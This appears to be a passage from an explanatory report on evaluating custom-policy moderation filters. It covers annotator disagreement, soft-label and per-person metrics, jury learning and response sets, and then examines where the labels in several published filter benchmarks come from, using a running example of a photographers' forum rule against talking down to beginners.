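They distinguish a weak form from a strong one. Under weak perspectivism, the photographers' forum would collect many members' views of "It's on page 12 of the manual", but could still reduce them to one label by a vote or a discussion. Only strong perspectivism changes what counts as a correct answer. Researchers keep all the labels when they train and score a model, so the test would record that six out of ten members see a violation.

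Cabitza and colleagues apply the idea to medicine as well as to language. In one of their examples, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the majority's labels represented the radiologists poorly. But a radiologist who dissents on 11% of images may be wrong about those, since the patient either has the condition or doesn't. The argument is more convincing for the tone of a reply, where there may be no fact beyond the raters' judgments.

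### Comparing shares of labels

A soft label is the share of people who chose each label. For the manual reply it is 0.6 "violation" and 0.4 "fine". If a filter's score is read as a prediction of that share, the two can be compared directly. Here are the members' views of three replies and the scores from two invented filters:

| Reply | Members who say "violation" | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
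| "...stick to your phone" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The pinned guide | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| "It's on page 12 of the manual" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares over all labels. For filter A on the manual reply, the distance is |1.00 − 0.60| + |0.00 − 0.40| = 0.80. With two labels, the distance ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a completely wrong one. Over the three replies, A's average distance is 0.27 and B's is 0.23.

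Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them:

divergence = ½ × Σ p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q × log₂(q/m)

Here p is the observed share of a label, q is the predicted share, and m is their average. For filter A on the manual reply, m is 0.8 for "violation" and 0.2 for "fine". The first sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2) = 0.151, and the second is 1 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322. Half of their total is 0.236. Over the three replies, A averages 0.079 and B averages 0.040. B wins more clearly on this measure because it penalizes A's unwarranted certainty more heavily.

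Yet A makes better decisions if the forum goes by majority opinion. With a threshold of 0.5, A flags the manual reply, as most members would, and B lets it through. An operator who compared the filters by distance alone would choose B, which gets more verdicts wrong.

A filter's score could mean the probability that a reply breaks the rule or the share of members who would say it does. A model like Shieldstral could assign a high probability to a violation while predicting that 40% of members would disagree. If its score is that probability, comparing it with the members' shares would wrongly penalise the model.

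### Predicting each person's label

A system can predict the correct share of people who object even when its predictions about individuals are wrong. Suppose two beginners and one regular object to the manual reply, while two other regulars don't. A system predicts that all three regulars will object and neither beginner will. Its predicted share is correct, three out of five, so its Manhattan distance is 0. But it is right about only one of the five people, so its error rate is 0.8.

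The third Learning with Disagreements competition tested systems on both kinds of prediction. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four datasets. The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that makes the same prediction for every item, based on what was most frequent in the training data, and lower scores are better.

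| Dataset | Labels | Error in shares: best / baseline | Error per person: best / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in 7,036 English replies | Scale of 1 to 6, from 4 to 6 people | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Irony in 18,778 social media replies in nine languages | Yes or no, from about 5 people | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (500 pairs) | Scale of −5 to 5, from the same 4 people | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
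| Whether one statement follows from another (500 pairs) | One or more of three labels, from a pool of 4 people | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

Not all the rows can be compared on their errors in shares, because they use different measures. For irony and for statements that follow from one another, the organisers used versions of the Manhattan distance. For the two graded scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far off a prediction is along the scale. If half the raters give a 1 and half give a 2, predicting that everyone gives a 1 gives an error of 0.5. If the second half had given a 6 instead, the error would be 2.5.

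In earlier years the organisers used cross-entropy, another measure of how well one distribution predicts another. They dropped it because of its counterintuitive properties. For example, a perfect prediction for the manual reply has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits instead of 0, so a filter would look worse on contested replies even if it predicted them perfectly.

The irony task is the most like moderation, since hundreds of people gave yes-or-no verdicts on short social media replies. It is also where the systems had the most trouble predicting individuals' labels. The best system got 28.9% of these labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other system significantly outperformed the baseline. The much larger gains in the last two rows come from datasets in which the same four people labelled the items and explained their answers. The leading systems used those explanations,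 which moderation datasets usually lack.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, is a language model whose prompt includes as many of a person's earlier labels as will fit. These examples helped a great deal, while adding the person's demographic details made almost no difference. So to predict what a particular member would find condescending, the photographers would probably learn more from twenty of that member's past verdicts than from the member's age and gender.

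### Scores by group and chosen juries

An operator can also score a filter separately for each group. Suppose the ten members include four beginners, who all object to the manual reply, and six regulars, of whom two object. Flagging the reply matches 100% of the beginners' labels and 33% of the regulars'. Passing it matches none of the beginners' and 67% of the regulars'. The overall scores, 60% for flagging and 40% for passing, don't show this difference between the groups.

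*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports a gap of this kind in an ordinary toxicity classifier. The ratings came from Kumar and colleagues and run from 0 to 4. On average, the classifier's prediction was 0.87 points away from a white rater's score and 1.12 points from a Black rater's.

One alternative lets the operator choose whose views decide. The operator describes who should fill twelve jury seats, such as six beginners and six regulars. A model predicts how individual annotators who fit the description would rate a new comment. The system then draws many juries at random from those annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. On comments it hadn't seen, the model's predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. Its errors also varied much less between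 racial groups, ranging from 0.57 to 0.65.

The system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a forum removes replies with an average rating of at least 1, and the model predicts that beginners will rate the manual reply 1.5 and regulars 0.6. A jury of four beginners and eight regulars averages (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.6)/12 = 0.90, so the reply stays. Swapping one regular for a beginner raises the average to 0.975, and swapping two raises it to 1.05, so the forum removes the reply. The founder can see that the outcome depends on two seats and has to decide whether beginners should fill them.

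Stanford HAI's figure of 14% for changed verdicts comes from a trial of this system in which content moderators put together 16 usable juries for an imaginary platform. Most of the changes were on divisive comments. The jury system also uses a different and more accurate model than the ordinary classifier, so some verdicts would presumably have changed even with a jury that mirrored the original annotators. The share that changed because of the moderators' choices could therefore be well below 14%.

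In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) focus on the views of the group a comment targets. Their system predicts which group that is and how individual annotators would rate the comment, then combines the two predictions to estimate how the group's members would react. Its error was 22% lower than the baseline's in predicting individual ratings and 33% lower in predicting how much annotators' ratings varied. Members of the targeted group are often scarce in the data, which makes their reactions harder to predict, but the paper also reports a 22% improvement in predicting their average rating.

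Unlike Opt-ICL's developers, Fleisig and colleagues found demographic information useful. They also found that questions about people's experiences online reduced the need for it. That would suit a small forum, whose members might be willing to say how long they have been taking photographs but not what their religion is.

Both systems predate the current generation of language models, and a newer model might well predict people better. But its predictions would still be guesses about what people would say. If the photographers scored their filter against predictions of beginners' labels, a mismatch could come from an error in either the filter or the predictor. They would need labels from real beginners to find out which.

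### Accepting more than one label

The methods so far all try to predict a person's label, but some people who choose "violation" would also accept "fine". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable. The labels a rater selects are called a response set.

Suppose ten trained reviewers do this for the manual reply. Three select only "violation", one selects only "fine", and six select both, so nine reviewers support "violation" and seven support "fine". If a label needs support from at least half of the reviewers, both labels are acceptable, and either answer from the filter counts as correct.

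If the form had forced everyone to pick one label, and the six undecided reviewers had split evenly, the result would have been six to four. Ten reviewers with firm views could produce the same result, but then only "violation" would have enough support. A filter that passes the reply is therefore wrong only when the reviewers have firm views.

Forced choices can also make a filter look worse than it is. Suppose all ten reviewers consider both labels reasonable but, when they have to pick one, give the writer the benefit of the doubt and choose "fine". The filter also rates the reply as borderline but tends to output "violation". An ordinary test counts this as an error, even though the filter's assessment matches the reviewers'. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a model with forced-choice tests sometimes led to one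 that performed up to 31% worse than the model selected by their own method. That is the worst case, so an operator should expect a typical loss to be smaller.

An early version of the paper *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* used toxicity data that lumped "not toxic" together with "hard to say", so the researchers had to guess how many of the people in that category would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed nobody would, the model Mistral Small made the same allow-or-block decision as the human raters on only 6% of comments. When they assumed 40% would, it matched the raters on every comment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement fell from 61% to 42%. The likely explanation is that Mistral Small called nearly everything toxic, and the second assumption made nearly everything count as toxic. An operator with the same data couldn't tell which model was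 better without knowing what the ambiguous answers meant.

The early version also suggests adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item with this option worked about as well for selecting models as three ratings per item without it. The simulated raters followed the instruction perfectly, but real ones may use "maybe" to avoid thinking.

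Scoring against sets of acceptable labels can raise a filter's accuracy. In the founder's invented test of 100 replies, the filter made 12 errors. Suppose the reviewers accept both labels for 10 of the replies, including 5 of those 12, and agree with the founder on the other 90. The filter's accuracy rises from 88% to 93%, but that figure includes 10 replies on which no verdict could have been wrong. On the 90 replies with one acceptable label, its accuracy is 83/90, or 92%. An operator should report that second figure along with the number of replies left out, because a vague enough rule would make both labels acceptable for every reply and give every filter 100%.

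*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) defines acceptability by the text of the rules instead of by how many people support a label. A decision is defensible if it follows from the item, the rules and the community's precedents without extra premises. It is robustly defensible if a rule clearly authorises it, and plausibly defensible if the rules are ambiguous but could support it. Otherwise it is indefensible. The proposed index is the share of decisions that are defensible at either level, with a target of at least 0.90.

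On this definition, hiding the manual reply because the rule could cover its tone is plausibly defensible, and so is leaving it up. Hiding it because its writer has been curt for years is indefensible, since no text given to the filter mentions that history. The definition suits custom policies because it depends on whether the decision follows from the policy. But reviewers still have to judge whether a rule is "genuinely" ambiguous, and they may disagree about that as much as they did about the reply.

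Neither approach detects arbitrary treatment. A filter could hide one member's "It's on page 12" and leave up another's identical reply, and both decisions would count as acceptable even though the two members would have good reason to complain. An operator who accepts more than one label should also check that the filter treats near-identical items the same way.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that a filter must eventually allow or block each item, however much opinions vary. Perspectivists can reply that operators have more options. The forum could hide replies that nearly everyone objects to and send those with a predicted share of objectors between 0.3 and 0.7 to a moderator. Predicted shares also let an operator change its threshold without collecting new labels. If the photographers decided to remove whatever one member in five would object to, filter B's score of 0.45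 for the manual reply would correctly lead to its removal. This argument works only if the operator uses the shares in such ways. If the forum just hides everything above 0.5, it should score the filter on its decisions to hide or allow replies.

**A few annotators don't represent a population.** Suppose 60% of a large forum's members object to the manual reply, and a filter predicts exactly 0.6. If five randomly chosen members label the reply, the expected Manhattan distance is 0.33, even though the prediction is perfect. With twenty members, it falls to 0.17. Part of the best system's 0.42 on irony is probably sampling noise, since those replies had about five labels each.

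Cabitza and colleagues recommend at least 12 raters for yes-or-no tasks, so that a majority can be statistically significant. With 12 raters, the split must be at least 10 to 2, because 9 to 3 could easily happen by chance if opinion were evenly divided. More raters don't help if they come from the wrong group. In the Learning with Disagreements competition, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether the systems could predict a new annotator's views.

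A method that keeps every label also keeps annotators' mistakes and treats them as differences of opinion. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge this and list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem. The disagreement deconvolution tries to separate them statistically. For the dataset about which statements follow from one another, annotators instead explained their labels, then judged in a second round whether each label and explanation was valid. The competition used only the first-round labels, so its systems may have earned points for predicting answers that the annotators would have taken back.

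A group's average can also hide differences within the group. If two beginners find a reply hurtful and two find it helpful, "beginners are neutral" describes none of them. The jury learning study offers some evidence of how much this matters. An ordinary classifier had an average error of 0.90. A version of the study's model that used only each annotator's groups reached 0.81, while the full model, which also modeled individual annotators, reached 0.61. Group membership alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

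Modelling individuals only partly answers this objection, because the jury's verdict is still an average. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this, and their interface shows where each juror stands within their own group. They also warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. The founder who gives beginners six seats on the jury has made a policy choice and should defend it as one.

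### Unclear text and clear disagreement

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls an item ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to judge it, and polyphonic if people can validly judge it differently even when its meaning is clear. An item can be both ambiguous and polyphonic.

The manual reply would be ambiguous if the reviewers saw it without the thread. It would be plainly fine if the beginner had asked "Which page is that on?" but would look unkind if they had said that they lost the manual. The forum can resolve this by showing the filter and the reviewers the whole thread. If the reviewers still disagree after reading it, the reply is polyphonic, and more context won't help. The founder then has to make a ruling or accept both labels.

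Khurana and colleagues proposed seven things that a model should do with subjective items, and checked 64 papers to see which of the seven they had evaluated. A model should recognise that an item is subjective, which kind of subjectivity it involves, and why. It should predict people's judgments accurately, reflect how common each opinion is, and represent minority views. It should also communicate all this without overwhelming the user.

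Most of the papers tested whether the model's predictions were accurate. None explicitly tested whether it could distinguish ambiguity from polyphony, only one tested whether it could identify why an item was subjective, and none tested how well it conveyed disagreement to a user. These counts are rough because the survey wasn't exhaustive and a single author classified most of the papers. But a moderator would want the neglected abilities, because a note such as "this may be a snub, depending on what the beginner asked" is more useful than a score of 0.6.

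Not all seven belong in a test of a custom-policy filter. A filter that enforces the founder's rule doesn't need to represent the views of members who dislike the rule, but it would help if it could flag cases the policy doesn't settle.

### Which score fits which rule?

Scoring a filter against the share of annotators who chose each label suits rules that depend on how members or beginners react, though the operator should also check the filter's decisions at its chosen threshold. If a rule is about beginners' reactions alone, a jury that includes regulars would enforce a compromise that the rule doesn't mention.

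Error per person matters when members can set their own filters. Each member then has their own policy, so a system that gets the forum's overall share right but individual members wrong is useless to them. The measure is of little use to a forum with one rule for everybody.

Sets of acceptable labels fit written policies best, if the people who choose the labels apply the policy rather than report their own reactions. The operator can then require a single label in clear cases and accept more than one where the policy doesn't settle the answer. When the founder rules on a contested reply and adds the ruling to the policy, that reply's set shrinks to one label, which the filter must match from then on.

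After such a ruling, scoring filters against the members' shares can favor the wrong filter. Under the guideline that accepts any accurate pointer to the answer, however brief, a filter that follows the policy and gives the manual reply a score of 0 has a Manhattan distance of 1.2 from the members' shares, out of a possible 2. A filter that ignored the policy and matched the members' share of 0.6 would have a distance of 0, the best possible result.

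## Where do the labels in current tests of custom-policy filters come from?

Seven published tests of custom-policy filters each give an item one correct label under a given policy, so a filter gets no credit for recognising that people disagree. People sometimes chose that label, but more often a language model chose it and people checked part of its work.

### Labels chosen by people

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on an internal golden set, where a model has to match the labels for several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right on 46.3% of items and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally.

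OpenAI doesn't say how many policies came with each item, so these low scores don't show how accurate the models were on a single policy. If errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on a single policy would get all five policies right on 46% of items. With ten policies, it would need to be right about 93% of the time to get the same score.

OpenAI also doesn't disclose who wrote the items, who labelled them or how many there are. This matters because the ranking of models changes with the labels. On ToxicChat, a public dataset of messages to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking scored higher than the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model (F1 of 81.0% versus 79.3%), but on the golden set it scored lower. For the ToxicChat test, OpenAI gave the models a short policy adapted from its own rules, but the labels came from people outside the company who had never seen that policy. An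 outsider can't tell which result better predicts how the models would handle a new policy.

Much more is known about *HateModerate*, a test built by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024). They started from the 41 guidelines on hate speech that Facebook published in 2022, such as a ban on comparing protected groups to animals, and recruited 28 graduate students in computer science. Seven students searched older hate speech datasets for posts that broke each guideline. They found very few matches for some guidelines, including only three for the rule against offering to change people's sexual orientation. They filled such gaps by writing posts themselves or having GPT-3 write them.

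Another 16 students then judged whether each hateful post matched its guideline, and the researchers removed a post if any student said no. Alpha for these judgments was 0.521, about as low as in the toxicity datasets. This figure must include the removed posts, since everyone who checked a remaining post agreed that it matched.

Between one and seven students checked each post, which made the rule much stricter for some posts than for others. If 70% of students would accept a post, it has a 70% chance of passing one check but only an 8% chance of passing all seven.

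The non-hateful posts are weaker evidence about Facebook's policy. Zheng and colleagues searched an older dataset for harmless posts that resembled the hateful ones, and again had GPT-3 write more. Two students checked whether each post was related to the guideline and agreed well (alpha 0.809), but a related post can still break the guideline. For most of these posts, the "non-hateful" label came from the older dataset, whose annotators weren't applying Facebook's rules. GPT-4 and one student later reviewed the posts labeled non-hateful and found that about 3.6% were hateful.

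The finished test has 7,704 examples. Zheng and colleagues used it on four classifiers with fixed categories, including Perspective, none of which could take the guidelines as input. The classifiers did better on severe violations such as threats of violence than on stereotypes. OpenAI's moderation service matched the policy most closely, and the other three often flagged harmless posts. These results are weak evidence of how well a filter would follow the guidelines if it were given them.

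### Labels chosen before the item was written

Hoover and colleagues built the dataset DynaBench along with their filter, DynaGuard. For the 543 test items, they and their industry partners listed 12 kinds of business impact and 16 ways a filter might fail, such as losing count or missing a violation that takes several steps to work out. For each item, they paired a kind of impact with a kind of failure, created a policy, and described by hand how a chatbot would break or follow it. Language models then helped write the dialogue, so the intended label was fixed before the dialogue existed.

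This avoids asking a model who broke the rule, but a dialogue might not turn out as planned. Several annotators checked 25 of the 543 items. They all agreed with the intended label on 24 and all disagreed with it on the other. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%.

Hoover and colleagues checked far more of the training data, which relied more on models. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with three language models, and removed rules that were ambiguous or badly formed. GPT-4o then labelled the dialogues one rule at a time. The researchers compared small batches of its labels with human ones, filtering out ambiguous policies and adjusting the prompt after each batch, until at least 90% matched. In a final check of 743 items, chosen to be harder than average, people agreed with 92.6% of the labels. Only one person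 reviewed each item, so the check can't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

On the test set, DynaGuard's best version had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. All three models are now old. The rules in DynaBench include "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion". *SafePyramid* argues that rules like "Never use emojis" make DynaBench closer to a test of following instructions than of applying a safety policy. Such rules also give people little to disagree about, which probably helped the annotators reach full agreement on the 25 test items.

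### Labels chosen by a vote of models

Language models wrote both the items and the policies for *SafePyramid* (June 2026). The researchers first designed templates for the types of rule they wanted. Grok 4.1 then wrote 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, covering ten subjects such as privacy and fraud. Each conversation has three policies. GPT-5.4 wrote the easiest, Gemini 3.1 Pro the middle one and Claude Opus 4.6 the hardest.

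The easiest policies contain about 16 rules that a filter can judge separately. The next level adds exceptions and conditions. On the photographers' forum, an exception might allow a bare page number if the beginner had asked for one. The hardest policies express similar rules through invented concepts, so that a filter can't rely on what it has already learned about safety.

After one model wrote a policy, the other three acted as validators. They answered a checklist of yes/no questions about each rule, cited evidence from the conversation, and voted on whether the conversation broke the rule. The majority vote decided the label.

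Experts then reviewed a random sample of cases in two rounds and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. The researchers removed cases from the sample if the experts rejected the label or thought that the rule or conversation could lead to ambiguous labels. The cases that no expert reviewed presumably still include a similar share of ambiguous ones as the sample did before any were removed.

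The table shows how often four configurations named exactly the rules that a conversation broke, usually five to seven of them.

| Filter | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions added | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

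OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these figures don't show the best a filter can do today. They also exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which made up 7.9% of cases for GPT-5.5.

The last two rows are useful to an operator with a long policy. gpt-oss-safeguard could apply many of the rules when it received them one at a time with any relevant exceptions, but it failed when it had to combine them itself. GPT-5.5 had other problems even with separate rules, and sometimes treated a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied as if the chatbot had endorsed it.

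Under exact matching, one wrong label is enough to make a perfect filter fail a case. Suppose that 99% of the labels for individual rules are correct and that the errors are independent. With 16 rules per policy, a perfect filter would score only 85%, because the other cases would each contain at least one wrong label. With the 33 rules of the hardest level, it would score 72%. If only 95% of the labels were correct, these scores would fall to 44% and 18%. It isn't clear whether the experts' figure of "over 90%" refers to single rules or whole cases. If it refers to whole cases, a perfect filter would score around 90%, and the models' low scores are mostly due to the models' own errors. If it refers to single rules, wrong labels could account for much of the shortfall.

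### Labels calculated by a program

An alternative is to ask models only for facts and let a program apply the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) did this for images. Three models answered 53 yes/no questions about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or was a recognised work of art, and the majority answer counted. Each policy was written both in words and as an executable rule, which turned the answers into a verdict. One policy for social media blocks exposed genitals unless the context is art, sport or a cultural custom, while a policy for families blocks them in every context. An oil painting of a nude would therefore be allowed under the first policy but violate the second.

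The test contains 2,000 pairings of 265 images with sets of policies, and nearly every image is labeled a violation in some pairings and not in others. The policy shift score takes pairs of cases in which the same image has opposite labels and counts a pair only if the filter gets both right. Because half the labels are violations, a filter that flags everything would have an F1 of about 67%, but its policy shift score would be 0. One small model came close to flagging everything on half of the test, with an F1 of 65.9% and a policy shift score of 2.0%. Song and colleagues' larger filter averaged an F1 of 76.9% and a policy shift score of 72.1%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 70.6% and 50.6%.

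The program applies its rules consistently, but the models' answers can still be wrong or debatable. People can disagree as much about whether a photograph is a work of art or a pose is sexually suggestive as about whether a reply is condescending. Song and colleagues report that the three models were unanimous on 97.5% of their answers. Most of the things the models looked for are probably absent from most images, which makes agreement easy. The other 2.5% comes to 11,882 split votes on 8,973 images, or 1.3 per image.

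People checked the labels in two ways. Some saw an image and its policies without the label and decided whether the image broke any of them. They matched the label 88% of the time on policies like those in the training data and 90% on new ones. In a separate check, reviewers who could see the label judged whether it was reasonable, and they accepted 95% of the labels for both kinds of policy.

Song and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that the task is hard, since people can easily miss a small clause that changes the answer. That is surely part of the reason, but people who see an answer may also persuade themselves that it is right, and "reasonable" is a lower standard than "correct". If a painting could fairly count as either art or pornography, a reviewer could accept the label while someone who hadn't seen the label chose the opposite. Reviewers were supposed to reject items that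 were too ambiguous, but a reviewer who already has a plausible answer may not notice the ambiguity. The 88% and 90% are better estimates of how often a careful person would reach the same verdict independently.

In October, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, used a program differently, to check a model's labels. Their test, PolicyGym, covers AI agents that act through software tools, such as one for transferring money. The policies come from templates for ten kinds of restriction, with details filled in to suit each tool, as in "Each transfer must not exceed $500". Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote requests to the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 played the agent and proposed actions without seeing the policy. It also labelled the actions as compliant or not, this time with the policy and a record of what happened when they were carried out.

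A program then checked the actions against the rule, and one person reviewed each of the model's labels. The researchers dropped any case that the program couldn't decide or the reviewer rejected. Of 2,160 candidate cases, 1,517 passed the program's checks. The human review and some trimming to equalise the number of violations and compliant cases reduced these to 1,374, so more than a third of the candidates were removed in total.

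In a later check, a reviewer who couldn't see the labels judged 100 of the surviving cases and agreed with the labels on 98 (kappa 0.96). This agreement is less impressive because cases that a person or the program had trouble with were already gone. Shang and colleagues say that the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels or the agreement between two independent people.

Their training data, which had no such human review, shows how a model and a program can differ even on simple rules. The program found a violation in 1,095 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 called 180 of them compliant. The opposite happened only 11 times. Nobody has determined which was right in all of these cases.

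The filter that Shang and colleagues trained let at least one forbidden action through in about 8% of the test cases that contained one. It wrongly blocked something in 7.5% of the harmless cases that resembled its training data and 5.9% of those that resembled it less. GPT-6-luna, working from the policy alone, missed violations in 14% to 17% of cases and wrongly blocked 15% to 19%. These error rates are respectable for rules about amounts, dates and record numbers, but they give little evidence of how well a filter would apply rules that depend on tone.

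### Binocular labelling

Chakrabarti and colleagues had to label the same content under many different policies to train and test CoPE, and doing it all by hand would have taken too long. They used a method they call binocular labelling, which looks at each policy through two wordings:

1. A person writes a policy, the main version.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning. People lightly edit the result, which becomes the alternative version.
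3. SafetyKit, a labelling tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a collection of posts under the alternative version.
4. SafetyKit labels the same posts again under the main version.
5. The team sets aside every post that got the same label both times. People review only the mismatches, and keep whichever label is more faithful to the main version.
6. The team rewrites the main version to remove the ambiguities they found, and starts again from step 2.

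The cycle ends when the F1 between SafetyKit's two sets of labels is above 0.9. People then make a last round of corrections, again by looking at posts on which SafetyKit's labels had differed.

Comparing a filter's verdicts under two wordings of a policy is a clever way to find bad wording. If "newcomer" and "beginner" produce different verdicts on the same reply, the policy probably needs a definition. The comparison also helps people find the posts where their review is most likely to be useful. Suppose SafetyKit flags 200 of 1,000 posts under each wording, with 180 flagged under both. The F1 between the two sets of verdicts is 0.9, and people have to review only the 40 posts where the verdicts differ, instead of all 1,000.

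But the method doesn't test for the agreement between independent human readers that Chakrabarti and colleagues require. The stopping rule has the same threshold of 0.9, but it compares one automated labeller with itself. SafetyKit might give the same label under both wordings because the policy is clear, or because it consistently applies one interpretation of a vague policy.

The main version of the photographers' rule bans "replies that talk down to beginners", and the alternative bans "responses that are condescending to newcomers". If SafetyKit classifies "It's on page 12 of the manual" as rude, it will probably flag the reply under both versions. The reply would then be among the 960 posts that nobody reviews at this stage, even though the forum's own members split six to four on it. The last round of corrections would catch it only if SafetyKit's verdict changed under some other draft.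 A rule could therefore pass with an F1 of 0.95 even if every panel of people who tried to apply it was split.

Chakrabarti and colleagues reduced this risk by avoiding criteria such as the author's intentions, so their policies are probably clearer than the photographers' rule. They repeated the procedure for stricter and looser versions of each policy. On the policies and posts held back for testing, CoPE had an F1 of 88% to 91% on hate speech, incivility, sexual content and self-harm. Its F1 was only 73% on harassment, one of the areas closest to the photographers' rule. The researchers don't know whether the harassment task is harder or its labels are less consistent. Having two people independently label a few hundred of the harassment posts would help to find out.

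### Why developers remove ambiguous items

Most of these developers tried to keep ambiguity out by rewriting or deleting unclear rules, or by dropping items that reviewers disputed. They had good reason to, because when a test allows only one answer per item, a contested item has to get a label that many careful people would reject. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are contested and their labels are effectively random. A filter that is right about every clear item would still score only about 95%, and a one-point gap between two filters could be luck. If the developers remove those 100 items, each remaining error is much more likely to be the filter's mistake.

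Clear items also suit the purpose of some tests. *SafePyramid* uses invented concepts to test whether a filter can follow unfamiliar instructions, and vague rules would obscure whether it can. CoPE's labels were also used as training data, and vague policies would have let the model guess the labels instead of reading the policies.

The score can mislead an operator who uses it to predict how a filter will perform on a live service, where contested items keep arriving. Suppose two filters each get 855 of the 900 clear items right, so both score 95%, but one flags all 100 contested items and the other flags none. If 100 of the clear items are violations, the first filter will hide almost twice as many posts as the second. Members would notice the difference within days, but the test can't detect it because it leaves out the contested items.

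For a rule about tone, most of the interesting items may be contested. In the founder's invented survey, 25 replies got at least one vote for implying that the beginner should have known the answer. The rule that Zheng and colleagues used would keep only the 6 with unanimous votes in the test as violations and drop the other 19, including the manual reply. A filter could then get a perfect score by recognising open contempt. Röttger and colleagues learned so much about hard cases because they kept only the disputed tweets.

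Removing disputed items can also remove clear ones. Shang and colleagues discarded cases that failed human review instead of correcting their labels. Some of those cases may have been obvious to the reviewer but mislabeled by Claude. Correcting the labels would have kept these cases, which would have been some of the most valuable in the test because a strong model had already failed on them.

So a low score on a cleaned test is more informative than a high one. If a filter often fails when the answer is clear, an operator has good reason to reject it, provided the labels are accurate. If it does well, the operator knows it can follow clear rules but still has to find out what it does with the manual reply. Developers could make this easier by publishing the items they removed, or at least saying how many there were at each stage, as Shang and colleagues do.

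### Who did what in each test

| Test | Policies | Items | Source of the labels | What people checked | What the developers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, golden set | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Zheng and colleagues, HateModerate | Facebook | Mostly posts from older datasets; some by GPT-3 or students | Older datasets, plus students' judgment of which guideline fits | Every item | Any item that one student rejected |
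| Hoover and colleagues, DynaBench test set | Researchers, with industry partners | Language models, from handwritten descriptions | The outcome planned in the description | 25 of 543 items | Ambiguous cases, as far as possible, when writing the items |
| *SafePyramid* | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.1 | Majority vote of three models | A random sample | Sampled cases that experts disputed or found ambiguous |
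| Song and colleagues, image test | Researchers | Images paired with sets of policies | Three models' votes on the content, converted by a program | Verdicts without the label, and a review of labels | Mostly images whose verdict doesn't depend on the policy |
| Shang and colleagues, PolicyGym | Researchers' templates, adapted to each tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5, with checks by a program | Every label once, and 100 cases again without the label | Cases that the program couldn't decide or the reviewer rejected |
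| Chakrabarti and colleagues, CoPE | Researchers, with rewording by Claude 3 Opus | Posts from public datasets | SafetyKit, with human corrections | Posts whose label changed with the wording | Unclear wording, and criteria such as the author's intentions |

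## When does a synthetic test set measure only agreement with its generator?

A small forum can copy the methods behind these tests in an afternoon. The founder gives a language model, known as the generator, the rule against "replies that talk down to beginners" and asks for 1,000 replies, some that break the rule and some that don't. The generator returns the replies with a label on each. This gives the forum a synthetic test set without anyone having to read the replies.

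The meaning of a score on this test depends on how much room the rule leaves for interpretation. If the rule is "Each transfer must not exceed $500", the generator and the operator would agree on nearly every case, so a filter that matches the generator also follows the rule. With the forum's rule, the generator has to decide what counts as talking down. If nobody else judges the replies independently, a high score shows only that the filter agrees with the generator's interpretation.

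### How the generator's reading gets into the test

The generator determines which replies the test contains. Asked for condescending replies, a language model will probably write many versions of "Did you even open the manual?" and few as plain as "It's on page 12 of the manual." The test then contains few replies that the founder and the generator would label differently.

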